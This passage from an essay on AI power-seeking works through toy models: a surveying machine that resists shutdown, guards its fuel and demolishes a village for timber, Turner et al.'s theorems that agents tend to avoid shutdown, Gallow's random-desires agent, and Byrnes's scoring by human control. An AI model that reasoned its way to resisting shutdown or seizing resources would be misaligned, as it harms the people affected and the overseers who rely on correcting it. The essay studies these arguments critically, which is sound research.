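| 10 | 40 | 56 |
| 100 | 400 | 776 |

Over five years, the machine does better to explore with one ship than to build a second, as Sharadin would expect. Over six years the two plans do equally well, and over longer periods building is better. Discounting can have the same effect as a short horizon. A machine that runs forever keeps mapping with one ship if it values each year's bays at 0.7 of the previous year's, but builds a second if the figure is 0.9.

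Suppose a failed attempt to double its fleet would leave the machine with no ships. Over ten years, it should try only if its chance of success is above 71 per cent. Over a hundred years, a 52 per cent chance is enough. However far ahead it looks, it should never try if failure is more likely than success. So Sharadin is right that an open-ended goal doesn't always favour pursuing more, but a long future makes pursuing more worthwhile in many more cases.

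The machine also has a reason to stay switched on. If someone turned it off for good after ten of its hundred years, it would map at least 360 fewer bays. It needs fuel for every voyage, so it gains by protecting its supply from anyone who might want the fuel for something else. By contrast, a machine that wanted to map exactly twelve bays could do so in three years with one ship, and a second ship would be useful only as insurance.

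This doesn't have to harm anyone if there is plenty of spare timber. But suppose the only timber is in the houses of a village, and the machine values leaving the village alone as much as 50 bays. If it plans ten years ahead, it leaves the houses standing, because the second ship adds only 16 bays in that time, but if it plans a hundred years ahead, the ship adds 376 and the machine pulls the houses down.

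Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a general result of this kind in 2015, which Thorstad restates. In their model, an agent divides its resources among several regions and adds up the value of what happens in each. Suppose the best and worst states of one region differ in value to the agent by at most c. If the agent can take resources from that region without using up what it invests there, and gain more than c elsewhere by doing so, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

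Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since people have always faced trade-offs between one place and another. He notes that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. They could also limit the value of other things, or forbid certain actions altogether. The survey ship example suggests that the large weight is less likely to last than the other two. A fixed value for the village protects it only until the machine can gain enough bays to outweigh it. Clara, the captain whose landfalls were worth less and less to her, could never gain more than 5 from them, so she would leave alone anything she valued at more than 5. An absolute ban on taking people's houses would also work if the machine could recognise houses.

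A painting machine can need much less. Suppose it works on one picture at a time and its only goal is to be painting. It would need a studio and perhaps fifty tubes of paint a year. It would have no use for a second studio, and if it spent a year taking over a paint factory, it would not be painting during that time.

A machine that wants to paint needs few resources in any one year, but its needs may grow. If it wants to paint for a million years, it will need fifty million tubes of paint and has a reason to guard them. It might also take extreme precautions to make even a small supply slightly more secure. And because software can copy itself, a machine that values its copies' painting as much as its own would prefer a million studios to one.

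The machine might instead have no preference about how long it goes on painting. It would choose to paint this morning if it could, as a person might choose to go for a walk. Switching it off at noon would cut the activity short but wouldn't defeat anything it was trying to secure. Of the goals described here, this one gives the least reason to seek power. It is open-ended, like the surveying machine's goal, but only the surveying machine always prefers more. That preference makes the ship dangerous when combined with a long future and too little concern about where the timber comes from.

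### Desires chosen at random

Nobody knows what goals an advanced AI system would have, so some researchers have asked what it would do if its goals were chosen at random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly assigns how much she values each possible course of events. These values are independent, so knowing how much she likes one course of events doesn't help predict how much she likes another. Gallow then checks whether some choices are more likely than others to have the highest expected utility.

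Between any two options, there is no bias at all. Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. If the random values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. A certain outcome gives 1 and an even chance of two outcomes gives about 0.71, because averaging two random values tends to produce something middling. Middling options are less likely to come out on top. They are also less likely to come out worst. The effect can be small, and in one of Gallow's illustrations the three options have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen.

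Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. There are three possible outcomes: a with her present desires, b with her present desires, and a with the new ones. If their values come from the same distribution, the best outcome is one where she keeps her present desires in two cases out of three.

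Sia's last bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. If she is offered five prizes one at a time and must stop when she takes one, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits. This bias differs from wanting to survive. In a game Gallow describes, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia, whose desires are random, is biased towards playing.

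Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or intelligence, and concludes that random desires give at best weak support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. But the machine with the survey ship doesn't have random desires. If it likes a future with ten new bays, it will like one with eleven even more, so we can predict that it will want fuel. An explorer may also have the opposite of Sia's first bias, preferring to sail to an unmapped coast rather than a known one. Gallow's results are therefore a good answer to the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek resources, but we can learn little from them about an AI system that loves exploring.

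### Counting the ways to stay switched on

By Thorstad's account, Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion in 2021 by counting reward functions. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on its left or one on its right, or shut down for good. Each room leads to further states, while shutdown leads only to itself.

Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states: shut down, in the library or in the kitchen. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this by swapping rewards between states. If the possibilities one action leads to include a copy of everything another action leads to, the first action is at least as good under most of the swaps. They suggest that capable agents would therefore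 tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad doubts that much follows about real AI systems. An agent acts on the reward function it has, regardless of how many others its designers could have given it, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, rob her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these actions make helping her a mistake, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to rob her.

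He also shows that the same counting can easily give the opposite answer. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If advanced agents really would go, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would see that Dreamland is just another kind of shutdown, the number of states isn't a good guide to what they want.

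Whether an agent stays in one place depends far more on what it values about the states available there than on how many there are. Consider a painter's studio, which is a little like Dreamland: it contains a huge number of possible pictures, and an agent that never left it would be no threat to anyone outside. If we only counted states, we might expect most agents to stay. But a machine whose goal is to explore would soon try to leave, while one whose goal is to paint might stay even if the studio were tiny.

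### Preferences about more than the future

In Turner and colleagues' theorem, rewards depend on states, but the painter who turned down the machine-made canvas cares about how her pictures come to exist. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this difference could matter for safety. An agent may judge its plans only by the state of the world afterwards, usually long afterwards, or it may also consider what happens along the way. Byrnes thinks the familiar arguments that AI would be dangerous mostly rely on the assumption that it would care only about the state of the world afterwards, and that people are not like that. His example is going to a football game, which people think of as a whole, including the journey, the match and what comes after.

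Byrnes has suggested that an AI system could judge a plan both by its result, such as a large number of paperclips, and by how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. The word "remain" matters because a plan to overthrow people and return their power a century later would fit the idea that humans end up in control, but not that they remain in control. Byrnes presents this as a direction for research, and has since become somewhat more sceptical of it.

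Critics have replied that a preference about the whole course of events is still a preference about what happens in the world, and that an agent can maximise it as ruthlessly as any other. They are right that an agent can maximise it this way. The surveying machine's utility function covers a whole history, since it assigns value to every bay along the way, and the machine still pulls down the village. A preference about the process makes a machine safer only if that process excludes the dangerous steps.

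One critic went further and said that, according to Turner's work, preferences over histories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. This is compatible with Shah's recipe, even though the recipe can fit a utility function over histories to any behaviour, including shutting down at once. Shah's claim is about what is possible, while the critic's is about what most such functions favour. But the critic's claim also depends on what a history records.

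Suppose a robot can shut down on Monday, or stay on and go left or right on each of the next three days. It ends up on the left, on the right, or switched off. If we give each of these three final states a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown has the highest value one time in three. If we give random values to histories instead, there are eight ways to spend the three days and only one way to be switched off, so shutdown is best one time in nine, as the critic would expect.

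Now suppose that a history also includes the commands the robot's program issues, and that the program keeps issuing "left" or "right" after the motors have been switched off. There are then eight histories with the robot off and eight with it on, so shutdown is best half the time. Turner and colleagues' theorem gives the same result if each history counts as a separate state, because each set of histories contains a copy of the other. So counting doesn't support a general claim that preferences over histories make agents seek more power, or less.

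Assigning values to histories at random is also a poor model of anyone who loves an activity. Most such assignments would favour a sequence of actions like "left, right, right" for no reason. A painter's preferences follow a pattern, which can include limits on how she gets what she wants, just as a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole without carrying it there. If a machine wanted to promote painting only by painting well, as Grietzer proposes, stealing paint would not count as success.

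Byrnes's critics have a more serious worry about how a machine would combine two scores like his. If it adds them, enough paperclips can outweigh any fixed penalty for taking control away from people, as enough bays outweighed the village. One critic considered multiplying them. A plan that scored 0 for human control would then be worthless however many paperclips it produced, but a plan that scored 0.1 could still come out ahead by producing enough of them. Suppose a plan that leaves people fully in control scores 1 and lets the surveying machine map 400 bays, for an overall score of 400. A plan that leaves people almost no control scores only 0.1, but if it gives the machine enough ships to map 5,000 bays, its overall score is 500 and the machine would prefer it.
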